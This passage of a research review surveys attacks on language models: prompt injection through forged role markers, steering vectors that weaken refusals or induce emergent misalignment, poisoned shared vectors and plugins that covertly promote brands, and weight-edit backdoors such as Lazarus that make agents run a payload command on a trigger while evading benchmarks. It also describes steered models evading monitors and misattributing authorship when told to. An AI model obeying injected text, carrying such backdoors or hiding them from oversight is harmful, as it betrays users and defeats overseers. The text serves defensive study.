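Yu, Xing and colleagues (*Readable Before Actionable*, 2026) ran that kind of test. They computed a role direction, the average difference in activations between text that served as an instruction and text that served as data. They took 100 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, and copied only the part of the activations along the role direction from the model's run on one request into its run on the other. In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82–98% of pairs. Copying everything except that part switched it in 4–7%.

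The result does not prove that the role signal controls behaviour. Both requests in each pair were genuine user requests that needed different tools, so the direction must carry something besides role.

Weakening the signal along the role direction also did little against realistic attacks. In 240 attacks set in a simulated Slack workspace, it left the injection success rate almost unchanged from 34.6%. Using a different direction, computed by comparing runs in which the attack had worked with runs in which it had failed, lowered the rate to 21.2%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. These results don't refute Ye and colleagues' account, because the role direction separated instructions from data, not user tags from tool tags. But their claim that the internal role signal causes obedience has not yet been directly demonstrated in realistic attacks.

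Yu and colleagues also tested whether an edit that works in one setting works in another. An edit using a direction learned from artificial tool outputs cut attack success in that setting from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had almost no effect on attacks through Slack or the agent's stored memory. A probe could still read the role after the researchers removed information about which of these channels the text came through. The role signal therefore looks like a shared mechanism when read with a probe, but no single edit to it worked in every channel. This is a problem both for defenders who want one fix and for attackers with write access who want one fixed change.

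Other work also separates what a probe can detect from what controls the model. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, a probe can detect an attack from the early layers, but interventions hardly affect whether the model complies until layer 19. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models contradictory formatting instructions from the system and the user. The models followed the system instruction in 10% to 96% of cases. Three models followed it less often than they followed the same instruction when both instructions came from the user, so in some models an attacker would gain no extra authority by passing text off as a system message.

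In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe predicted which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow with up to 97% accuracy. Yet adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes to the model's activations raised the rate at which it obeyed the system instruction only from 13.2% to 15.6%. Adding the average direction of four probes, each trained on one type of conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

The correlation holds in newer models. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 and ran 2,000 injections on each. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random attack above a random harmless text, where 0.5 is guessing. For attacks that succeeded, the probes scored 0.82 on Qwen3.6 and 0.80 on Gemma 4. For attacks that failed, they scored 0.63 and 0.76. But a method that measures how far attention moves away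 from the user's instruction predicted success better than role did, scoring 0.95 and 0.89.

### How much the tags count

Later experiments suggest that Ye and colleagues go too far when they write that, to a model, "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one". Software can pass a role marker to the model either as a reserved token, which has its own learned representation, or as ordinary characters that spell the same thing. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for forged markers inside tool outputs. On three of four model families, using ordinary characters lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the difference was 8 points. Reserved tokens therefore carry authority in most of these models, even if the style of the text can overrule them.

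In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that models use both content and structure to judge who is speaking, but in different proportions. They asked models whether a snippet of a conversation had come from a tool. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake structure did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content.

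An attack that combined the two worked on every model tested. In simple office tasks, the injected request succeeded more than 95% of the time against all models except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). On harder tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, the models carried out injected requests 63% to 104% as often as the same requests from the real user. These tests let the attacker insert any text into a tool's output, but some real systems would filter that text.

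Edelman and colleagues trace the weakness to training. In ordinary conversations, the style, the layout and the real markers all agree, so a model can identify roles from any of them. It doesn't have to learn to rely on the real markers, which are the only cue an outsider can't fake. To show this, they trained a tiny two-layer transformer. After ordinary chat training, it identified roles by content. After further training on misleading content, it used markers instead, but did not distinguish genuine markers from fake ones.

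### Defences

Training does help models keep to the hierarchy of roles. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between roles while another model kept searching for instructions that would break the hierarchy. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the trained model kept to the hierarchy on 88.2% of prompts, up from 63.8% before training, but still failed on about one in eight. The experiment measured only the model's answers, so it is unclear whether the model learned to track roles better or to recognise more attacks.

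The difference matters for attacks nobody has thought of yet. When Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B against misleading content, it resisted new examples of that kind but remained vulnerable to most fake structure. Training it against fake structure did not protect it against misleading content. Ye and colleagues say the leading closed models now mostly resist invented reasoning, but apparently by learning to distrust reasoning in general, including their own.

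Another approach is to detect the confusion as it happens. The software that runs a model always has access to the true role of each message, so Edelman and colleagues trained role probes and flagged any tool output that the model represented as user text. The probes separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly in settings that were not part of their training, and they worked best when trained on conversations made of random tokens. The probes can't detect an injection that succeeds without impersonating anyone.

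Asking the model who had written each passage was much less secure, because an attacker could add an instruction to lie about it. With that instruction, Gemma 4 31B misattributed almost none of the injections when asked, which hid the attack.

High scores for such detectors can be misleading. Kale and Vishwanath showed that seven statistics about the position and length of messages were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test for injection probes, without any access to the model. The probes had partly learned when injections tend to arrive. Adding harmless conversations that matched the attacks in position and format cut false alarms on clean conversations from 41–80% to 4–27% across six models. They did not test attackers who try to evade the probe. This matters in practice because Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

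Complete protection may require a different design. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible if a model represents instructions and data in the same space and nothing enforces a separation. Edelman and colleagues point out that a two-layer transformer could in principle read every role correctly from the reserved markers. The two claims are compatible because a passage can still influence a model's behavior when the model has correctly identified who wrote it.

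### What access control can and cannot stop

Restricting access to weights and activations does not prevent these attacks. The attacker may not even be a user of the model, since writing a web page that someone's agent will read is enough. Because nobody has tampered with the weights, the model's integrity is intact by Banerjee and Aarne's definition, even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

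An injection has a narrower reach than a changed weight because it affects only the conversations that contain it. It also leaves its text in the logs, where an investigator can find it. But every application built on the model inherits the same weakness, and a single page containing an injection can reach many agents.

Role confusion can cause failures even without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. An agent that does this can itself approve an action that a person was supposed to authorise.

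The software around the model can also assign text to the wrong role before the model reads it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which this software places outside text at a higher level of the hierarchy. Even a model that tracked roles perfectly would obey that text, because it would carry the wrong tag. Access controls therefore have to cover who can get text into each role, as well as who can change the model.

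Tightly restricting access to a model's internals can also hinder defenders. A role probe has to read activations, and a business that builds on a closed model normally can't access them. The business has to rely on the provider to run the probe and pass on any warning.

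## Steering vectors: one added direction, effects across tasks

The binding experiments depended on knowing where each fact stood in a text or which pair a question was about. Steering depends on neither. The software that runs the model adds the same fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations on every request:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one token after a particular layer, $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ scales the vector, and $h'$ is what the later layers receive in place of $h$. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the vector's direction. Some researchers add the vector at every token, and others only at certain tokens.

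Researchers usually make a steering vector by running the model on texts that show a trait and on matching texts that lack it, then taking the difference between the average activations. If the texts differ in politeness, adding the vector to the model's activations should make its answers more polite, without anyone having to find a circuit or change the weights.

The software adds the vector on every run, so steering works like a lasting edit until somebody removes the vector. This makes it a much better candidate than the binding experiments for the single fixed change that a wide attack would need. The attacker still needs write access, or has to get someone who has it to install the vector.

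### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that chat models have a refusal direction in activation space that influences whether they decline a request. Removing it led models to answer harmful requests, and adding it led them to refuse harmless ones.

Later work found that the refusal direction varies with the kind of request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of request that models decline, from hate speech to questions with missing information. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point opposite ways. In Gemma-2-9B, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles.

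Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused harmful requests more often, and its refusals of harmless requests rose correspondingly. Joad and colleagues call this "a shared one-dimensional control knob". The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. For example, one led it to cite a policy and another led it to ask for details.

Removing a direction was more selective. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models largely stopped declining harmful requests, but they still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that they had other reasons to decline, such as incomplete requests or ones beyond their abilities. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals much more broadly.

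Refusal is therefore a better documented shared mechanism than binding, in the sense that adding one fixed direction changes the model's response to many kinds of request. But adding it only makes refusal more or less likely, so it would not make the model assign the landlord's repairs to the tenant in a summary.

### Side effects of ordinary vectors

A steering vector made for some other purpose can unintentionally change how readily a model refuses harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Their vectors encouraged traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, which have no obvious connection to refusing. They gave the steered models harmful requests, both plain and combined with simple jailbreaks, which are prompts written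 to get round a model's refusals. The attack success rate was the share of requests that drew an answer GPT-4o-mini judged unsafe.

The effect was largest in Qwen2.5-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 4% of the harmful requests without steering. Steering it towards self-awareness raised this to 42%, and also using a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%.

Those figures are extreme, and on plain requests steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 points. Part of the 80% must also come from the jailbreak, because steering never raised the rate by more than 57 points in any setting. Some vectors made models safer, lowering the rate by as much as 50 points. A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of whether its vector would raise or lower the rate. For instance, steering towards coordination with other AI systems made models harder to attack.

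A vector's angle to the refusal direction was a much better guide. Suppose that activations had only two dimensions and that refusal lay along $(1,0)$. Someone adds the vector $(-3,4)$ because the trait they want lies along the second axis. The activations move 4 units towards the trait, but they also move 3 units away from refusal, which nobody asked for. If $r$ is the refusal direction, with length 1, subtracting the overlap gives

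$$v_\perp = v - (v \cdot r)\,r = (-3,4) - (-3)(1,0) = (0,4)$$

The corrected vector still moves the activations 4 units towards the trait and no longer touches refusal.

In five of the six models, the angle accounted for 85–91% of the variation in how much different vectors helped or hindered one of the jailbreaks. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it accounted for only 2%. But when Li and colleagues removed the overlap from their vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by just 11–25%, depending on the model. For Qwen 14B under that jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

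In the two-dimensional picture, the correction would have removed the side effect completely. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal occupies more than one dimension, so a vector at right angles to the measured direction can still affect refusal through the others. Later layers may also restore the part that the correction removed. Multiple dimensions could also explain why the angle predicts the damage so well even though removing the overlap repairs so little of it, since vectors that oppose the measured direction may tend to oppose the unmeasured ones too.

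This study involved no tampering. A business that added a vector to give its assistant a certain personality could unknowingly weaken the assistant's refusals, and the model would otherwise seem to work as intended.

### From insecure code to unrelated harms

Steering can also spread the effects of narrow bad training. Researchers had already found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in areas unrelated to code, which is known as emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector could do the same without changing the model's weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, averaged the resulting change in its activations, and added that average change to the original model's activations.

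They then gave the steered model harmful requests from two standard tests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, in 16 categories, including disinformation and economic harm. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for harm and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was harmful and scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence.

The steered model gave such answers to 23.3% of the requests in StrongREJECT and 35.3% of those in HEx-PHI, in all 16 categories, while the unsteered model gave none. Both rates were higher than those of the fine-tuned model that the vector came from (19.8% and 28.7%). The same was true of all six models in the study, with StrongREJECT rates from 11% in Gemma3-12B to 58% in Qwen2.5-32B. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also made Qwen3.5-27B misaligned.

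The effect depended heavily on how the researchers made and used the vector. Vectors derived from secure rather than insecure fine-tuning produced no comparable rise in misaligned answers. In one series of tests on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.3% at strength 1 and 37.4% at strength 2.5. At strength 5 it was zero, but only because the model had stopped making sense, with only 4 of its 313 answers passing the coherence threshold.

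The choice of test also limits the evidence from the 16 categories. Every request was harmful, so a model that had merely stopped refusing would count as misaligned in all of them. Cao and colleagues note that earlier research distinguished emergent misalignment from a loss of refusal, because fine-tuned models could still refuse direct harmful requests while giving worse answers to open-ended questions. The steered models may therefore have had a single fault, weaker refusal, across all 16 categories. That would still be a shared mechanism failing across many topics, but a less surprising one.

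Either way, inspecting the model's weights would have revealed nothing wrong. Cao and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations cover the steering a company deploys as well as the model.

### Vectors from strangers

So far, the harm has come from vectors that the researchers made themselves. But people also share steering vectors and the texts used to compute them, and a user who installs a shared vector lets its maker indirectly change the model's activations.

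Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, studied an attacker who changes 4–6% of the tokens in a shared dataset without touching the victim's model. The changes make the vector computed from that dataset point partly away from refusal. The vector still has its advertised effect on ordinary requests, but it also weakens the model's refusals of harmful ones.

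The researchers tested eight combinations of model and trait, using small models from two open-weight families. With the tampered vectors, attacks succeeded 20–55% of the time, 19 to 51 percentage points more often than with clean vectors. An attacker could even supply a certificate that the vector was correctly computed from the texts. The certificate would pass the user's check, because the fault is in the texts and the calculation is sound.

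As a defence, the researchers removed the part of each vector that overlapped with the refusal direction. This closed about 82% of the gap between tampered and clean vectors and did no harm on ordinary requests. Li and colleagues got much less from the same kind of correction. This may partly be because the two studies measured slightly different things. It may also be because tampering aims the vector at the refusal direction, so the correction removes most of the harm, whereas an accidental side effect can lie in any direction.

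Ready-made steering plugins pose a wider risk because they can contain more than a steering vector. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight open-source steering libraries. They found that the libraries didn't adequately check that a plugin was the one its publisher had released, gave plugins more privileges than they needed, and did no monitoring while the model ran.

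The researchers then built a plugin that refused harmful requests as advertised but also promoted chosen brands when users asked for recommendations. Across five models and six brands, the promotion succeeded up to 97.8% of the time. Their defence, which suppresses unusual changes to activations during a run, cut the success rate by 80% in the configuration they tested.

This is the clearest case of subversion among the steering studies, because the altered model serves somebody's commercial interests. The model would also pass a test of whether it still refuses harmful requests. Even so, recommending one brand over another is favouritism, which doesn't require the model to attribute anything to the wrong person.

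### The cost of a strong push

The incoherent answers at high strength in Cao and colleagues' experiment suggest that steering has a limit, because stronger steering makes the model more likely to produce text that no user would accept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that coherence also fell as steering grew stronger in two very large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. An attacker therefore has to find a strength that changes the model's behaviour but keeps its text coherent, and Cao and colleagues' results show that such a strength can exist.

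Better methods could widen that range. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as change along directions that nobody meant to change. If $f$ stands for one of those directions, the damage is the average over all of them of the squared change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f \cdot (h' - h)\right)^2\right]$$

If someone used the earlier vector $(-3,4)$ only to lower refusal, the 4 units along the second axis would be damage. If that axis were the only other direction, the total damage would be $4^2 = 16$.

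In real models the directions are not independent, and a push along some of them disrupts the model far more than a push of the same size along others. Nguyen and colleagues' method, COAST, looks for the least damaging way to reach a given alignment with the target direction. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell as their measure of damage rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on each of six tests.

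In Gemma-2-9B, adding a vector strongly enough to succeed 30–40% of the time lowered performance on other tasks by 10–20%. COAST improved accuracy by up to 20% over simple addition at the same success rate, but it was only slightly better than an existing method that rotates the activations towards the target. In Gemma, average success was 19.5% against 19.3%, and average accuracy 72.2% against 71.9%.

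In these experiments, steering succeeded when the model complied with harmful requests. A method that makes steering safer for a company to use would therefore also leave fewer signs of a malicious vector, because a drop in ordinary performance is one of the easiest signs to check for.

Steering can also work as a defence. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to hide their own mistakes, then steered them towards honesty. They compared adding a vector at every token with two selective methods that correct a token's activations only when they fall below a threshold along the honesty direction.

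All three methods made the models considerably more honest. In Llama, the two selective methods also raised the score on MASK, a standard honesty test, from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%, respectively. Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial data lowered its score to 46.2%, and applying the same honesty vector with these two methods raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%. The vector came from the model before that fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning had apparently not moved the honesty direction very far.

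Adding the vector everywhere lowered Llama's scores on three tests of general ability and made it repeat itself in long conversations. The selective methods did less damage, but one still reduced Llama's general ability when steering it towards honesty, because activations from ordinary text often fell near or below the threshold.

A company that defends its model this way needs software that can rewrite activations on every request. It also has to protect the stored vectors and thresholds as carefully as the weights.

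### Noticing the push

A model that could detect steering might warn its users. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether a vector had been added to their activations and what concept it represented. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and identified the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven reported steering on unsteered text.

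Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tested whether detection helped five of the models resist steering. They steered the models towards a particular wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions from the PopQA dataset.

| Model | Vectors detected before training | Vectors detected after training | Target wrong answer given before training | Target wrong answer given after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
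| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Every model became easier to steer after training, partly because strong steering had often made the original models incoherent. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent at the same strength, and their fluent answers were disproportionately the wrong ones the researchers had chosen. Incoherence normally limits what an attacker can achieve by steering, and the training weakened that limit.

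Detection also usually failed for unfamiliar vectors. Gemma detected most vectors from methods whose results resembled those in its training, but at most 9% of those from methods whose results were very different. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that it had learned to recognise certain directions rather than anomalies in general. The training also lowered Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the training's changes to the weights by a tenth preserved detection but raised the score only to 33.2%.

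Some open-weight models may detect steering without special training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms in these models. Removing refusal directions improved detection by 53%, so refusal may be part of the reason models don't report steering more often.

Other researchers doubt that such reports reflect any awareness of steering. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), yes-or-no tests are unreliable in small models because steering can make the models more likely to answer "yes" to any question, even whether humans can breathe underwater. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), models had to say whether their input had been changed, their activations had been changed, or neither, and they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of change apart. A model that reacts to anything unusual might still help detect attacks, but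 it would presumably flag odd documents too.

Software that reads a model's activations can detect steering without relying on the model's own reports. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a simple probe on later layers separated altered runs from unaltered ones without error in two models. In *SteeringFrames* (2026), the steering came from innocuous-looking changes to images, so the attacker needed no write access. A monitor on the relevant direction caught 91–100% of the steered prompts, with false alarms on 5% of normal ones. Monitors on random directions did much worse.

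These monitors, like the trained models, work best when the defender knows roughly what to look for. Steering can also make a monitor built for another purpose ineffective. In *SteeringFrames*, the refusal direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly before steering, with an AUROC of 0.99. Steering towards compliance reduced the AUROC to 0.55, close to guessing.

### From unsafe answers to misattribution

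Most of the attack studies measured safety failures. The studies by Li, Cao, Aidakhmetov, Nguyen and their colleagues all counted harmful answers to harmful requests. There is much less evidence on misattribution, and the study closest to that topic is one of the oldest.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used BigToM, a set of stories about true and false beliefs that Prakash and colleagues later used to study lookbacks. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The model has to say what Noor believes is in the pitcher.

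The researchers found directions in the outputs of certain attention heads that distinguished what a character believed from what was true. They pushed the activations towards "the character believes this, but it is false". In Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on stories with false beliefs and fell from 95% to 85% on stories with true beliefs. Random directions had hardly any effect.

Zhu and colleagues used steering to try to improve the model. In Mistral, it raised the share of stories the model got right in both versions from 31% to 58%. In DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of steering raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered it on true beliefs from 73% to 63%, and the share right in both versions barely changed, from 37% to 38%. This suggests DeepSeek became more likely to treat any character as mistaken, whether or not the story supported it. If so, some of its errors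 would be real misattributions, such as saying Noor doesn't know about a swap she watched. Others may be invalid answers, which became more common in Mistral as the steering grew stronger.

The directions also carried over to other tasks. Zhu and colleagues derived directions from questions about belief and used them on questions where Mistral had to infer a character's belief from the character's actions. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 22% to 38%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%. This is the closest steering research comes to showing that one direction can disturb a shared mechanism for attributing beliefs across several tasks. The evidence is limited to two small models and multiple-choice questions about a single set of stories.

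The PopQA experiment measured something related, since a wrong answer to one of its questions attaches a false fact to a person or thing. But the questions test facts stored in the model's weights rather than facts from a document in its prompt, and the researchers had to choose a wrong answer for every question.

A third kind of false attribution concerns the model itself. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a vector meant to make models claim to be conscious. In Qwen3.5-9B, adding the vector instead of subtracting it raised the model's ratings of its own mental attributes by 3.5 points on a scale from 0 to 9. It also raised the model's ratings of plainly false attributes, such as holding a passport, by 3.4 points, while accuracy on general knowledge stayed the same. The model became more willing to claim almost anything about itself, a consistent error that a test of general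 knowledge would have missed.

Steering lends itself to this kind of general bias much more than to a swap. Feng and Steinhardt's swap needed opposite changes at the two countries. A steering vector that adds the same numbers everywhere moves both labels together. If $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the labels for a landlord and a tenant, then

$$(b_1 + \alpha v) - (b_0 + \alpha v) = b_1 - b_0$$

Adding the vector leaves the difference between the two parties unchanged, at least in the layer where the software adds it. Later layers could still respond to the vector in ways that confuse the parties, but the addition itself does not swap them. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports results consistent with this: steering changed traits and style well but handled factual knowledge about people poorly.

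Steering can also make a model work from a wrong fact, which is different from making it give a wrong answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained models to keep a written record of a changing state as they read a series of moves. They then edited the activations at one entry without altering the visible text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on the other. Random edits of the same kind had this effect about 2% of the time.

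Ordinary steering vectors, by contrast, did little on two language tasks when they were only as large as the change that normally occurs in the model during the task. Shih and colleagues found that effective vectors were 26 times that size for translating words into Spanish and 77 times for putting verbs into the past tense. These large vectors seem to have pushed the model towards the right kind of output without recreating the internal state that normally produces it.

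That difference could determine whether an attack on a long summary works. If a model has really recorded that the tenant pays for the roof, it can carry the error into every later paragraph. In one version of the state-tracking task, the model followed the edited state about 86% of the time at each of the next three steps. Shih and colleagues got that consistency by making a precise edit at one known token, in models specially trained to write down the state they were tracking.

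## Edited weights, in the file and in the running machine

An edit to a model's weights lasts, whereas a steering vector works only while the software keeps adding it. Two demonstrations from autumn 2026 reached a model's weights in different ways. Microsoft researchers edited the saved model before deployment, and the security firm Eclypsium tampered with the system underneath a running one.

### A backdoor in seven neurons

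*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method for hiding a backdoor in an AI agent. An agent works in a loop in which the model writes text, the surrounding software finds and runs any command in that text, and the model sees the result. Anyone who can make the model write a particular command can therefore make the agent run it.

The attacker in this study can change the model's weights before deployment but cannot control the agent's software, its standing instructions or the user's computer. The attacker picks a trigger, which is an ordinary piece of text such as the name of a code repository in the user's request or the name of a server in a program's output. The attacker also picks a payload, which is the command the model should write once the trigger has appeared. A very short command can fetch and run a much longer program, so the damage depends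 on what the agent is permitted to do and hardly on the size of the edit.

The researchers edited six or seven neurons in the last MLP block, which has more than 12,000 neurons in Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B. In most tests, the payload only printed a harmless message. They fitted each edit on recorded agent sessions and tested it on new ones. The results below are for a trigger placed in a program's output.

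| Model | Neurons edited | Sessions used to fit the edit | Payload predicted when the trigger appeared | Payload predicted without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% |

The method also worked on Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT.

If $n$ independent tests produce no accidents, the true accident rate $p$ could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Nemotron had no accidents in 2,169 test sessions without the trigger, so its true rate could be as high as 0.14%, or about 1,400 per million sessions. Such accidents are one way a victim might discover the backdoor.

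The success rates measure what the model predicts when it reads a recorded session. Zeng and colleagues say that tests in which triggered models act freely are still needed to show how a complete attack would go.

To measure the effect on ordinary behaviour, they compared the next-token probabilities of the original model, $\mu$, with those of the edited model, $\mu'$, on texts $x$ without the trigger. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

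$$\sum_t \mu(t \mid x)\,\log \frac{\mu(t \mid x)}{\mu'(t \mid x)}$$

which is 0 when the two models agree exactly. For the second row of the table it averaged 0.0022, meaning roughly that the tokens the original model favoured became 0.2% less likely. But the first version of the same edit, before the researchers refined it, scored 2.82, which makes those tokens about one-seventeenth as likely. Using neurons that the model barely needs did not by itself protect its ordinary behaviour.

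Zeng and colleagues call the backdoor "invisible to benchmarks". That is slightly too strong, but a tester would have had trouble telling the two edited copies of Qwen3.6-27B from the original by their scores. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited copy completed 37. With one attempt at each task, a difference of four could easily be chance. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the edited copies scored up to 4 percentage points lower than the original with one attempt at each problem, and up to 7 points lower, or two problems out of 30, with eight attempts.

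### Dormant parts and shared parts

The neurons in Lazarus were dormant, meaning that suppressing them barely changes the model's predictions on normal text. An attack on a reused mechanism would instead corrupt a part that the model uses constantly. That attack seems easier to catch, since it would disturb many tasks and give testers many chances to notice a problem.

Only half of that argument has direct support. Zeng and colleagues show that an edit to dormant neurons can leave ordinary behaviour nearly intact, but the claim about shared parts is an inference from their result. The closest evidence for it comes from Li and Subramani, who found that knocking out the parts two tasks had in common lowered accuracy on every task, though knocking out a part is much cruder than editing it.

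The inference can be put in numbers. Suppose an edit spoils a share $p$ of ordinary answers, and a tester who sees a spoiled answer recognises it with probability $q$. The chance of catching at least one in $n$ tests is

$$1 - (1 - pq)^n$$

If a corrupted binding mechanism spoiled 5% of answers and testers recognised one spoiled answer in five, $pq$ would be 1%, and 300 tests would have a 95% chance of catching the fault. But if the error appears only after a trigger that no tester types, $p$ is zero and no number of tests will catch it.

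The weak point is $q$. A model could swap the landlord and tenant in every lease it read and still do well in a mathematics competition, because the problems don't test whether it can tell which of them has to repair the roof. A widespread error gives testers more chances to catch it only if some of their tests check who did what.

A busy part can also be edited without much disturbance. Rank-one editing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a table of weights $W$ in an MLP block to $W + uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are lists of numbers. For an input $x$, the block's output then changes by

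$$u\,(v \cdot x)$$

which is zero for any input at right angles to $v$. This makes it possible to change what the model recalls about one subject while leaving most other inputs alone, even though the same table serves all of them. In 2023 the company Mithril Security used rank-one editing to make an open model, GPT-J-6B, repeat a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. As Zeng and colleagues recount, the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

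Whether testers notice an edit depends on how many ordinary answers it changes, which is not quite the same as how often the model uses the edited part. Mithril's model could pass because almost none of the questions it was asked involved the one false fact. An attacker who wants errors in every application can't rely on this, because the edit would have to change many ordinary answers.

A trigger can restore some secrecy. Zeng and colleagues cite three published attacks, JailbreakEdit, DualEdit and SteerEdit, that edit MLP weights to make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests containing a trigger. The attacks try to limit changes on requests without the trigger. They exploit a shared mechanism, since the same refusal direction influences the answers to many kinds of request. But the mechanism fails only when the trigger is present, so the attack is harder to notice but affects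 fewer requests. These attacks also only need to make refusal less likely, whereas the binding experiments showed that swapping a landlord and a tenant requires two opposite changes.

A Lazarus payload that works in one agent may be meaningless text in another, because each agent's software recognises commands only in its own format. The researchers trained one edit of Qwen3.6-27B to use many formats, this time with a command to delete a decoy folder. The edited model predicted the correct action in 26% and 75% of triggered sessions in two agents whose formats it had trained on, and in 40% in a third agent whose format was new to it. A corrupted binding mechanism would not have this limitation, because a false statement about who owes what needs no special format and would mislead a reader in any application that displayed it.

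A payload in dormant neurons is also easier for a defender to deal with than one in a shared part. A defence from 2018 prunes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary data and then retrains the model a little. Zeng and colleagues accept that their edited neurons are natural candidates for such pruning, but caution that this doesn't show that any particular pruning rule would remove the payload. A defender couldn't prune a shared part in the same way without losing the tasks that depend on it.

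### How altered models reach users

A saved copy of a model's weights is called a checkpoint. People who run open-weight models on their own computers often download a checkpoint that somebody other than the developer has compressed to fit a smaller machine, fine-tuned for a particular job or merged with another model. These ordinary, useful services give a stranger a legitimate reason to change the weights. The user expects the file to differ from the original, so a difference alone raises no suspicion.

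Two days after Microsoft announced Lazarus, its security researchers published a broader account of this supply chain, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). *Trained to betray* discusses attacks on coding agents through post-training, the further training that turns a general model into a useful assistant. An attacker can poison a dataset or a checkpoint, and either can lead to remote code execution, where the attacker's program runs on the victim's computer. A poisoned checkpoint already contains the bad behaviour, while a victim who uses a poisoned dataset unknowingly trains it into the model.

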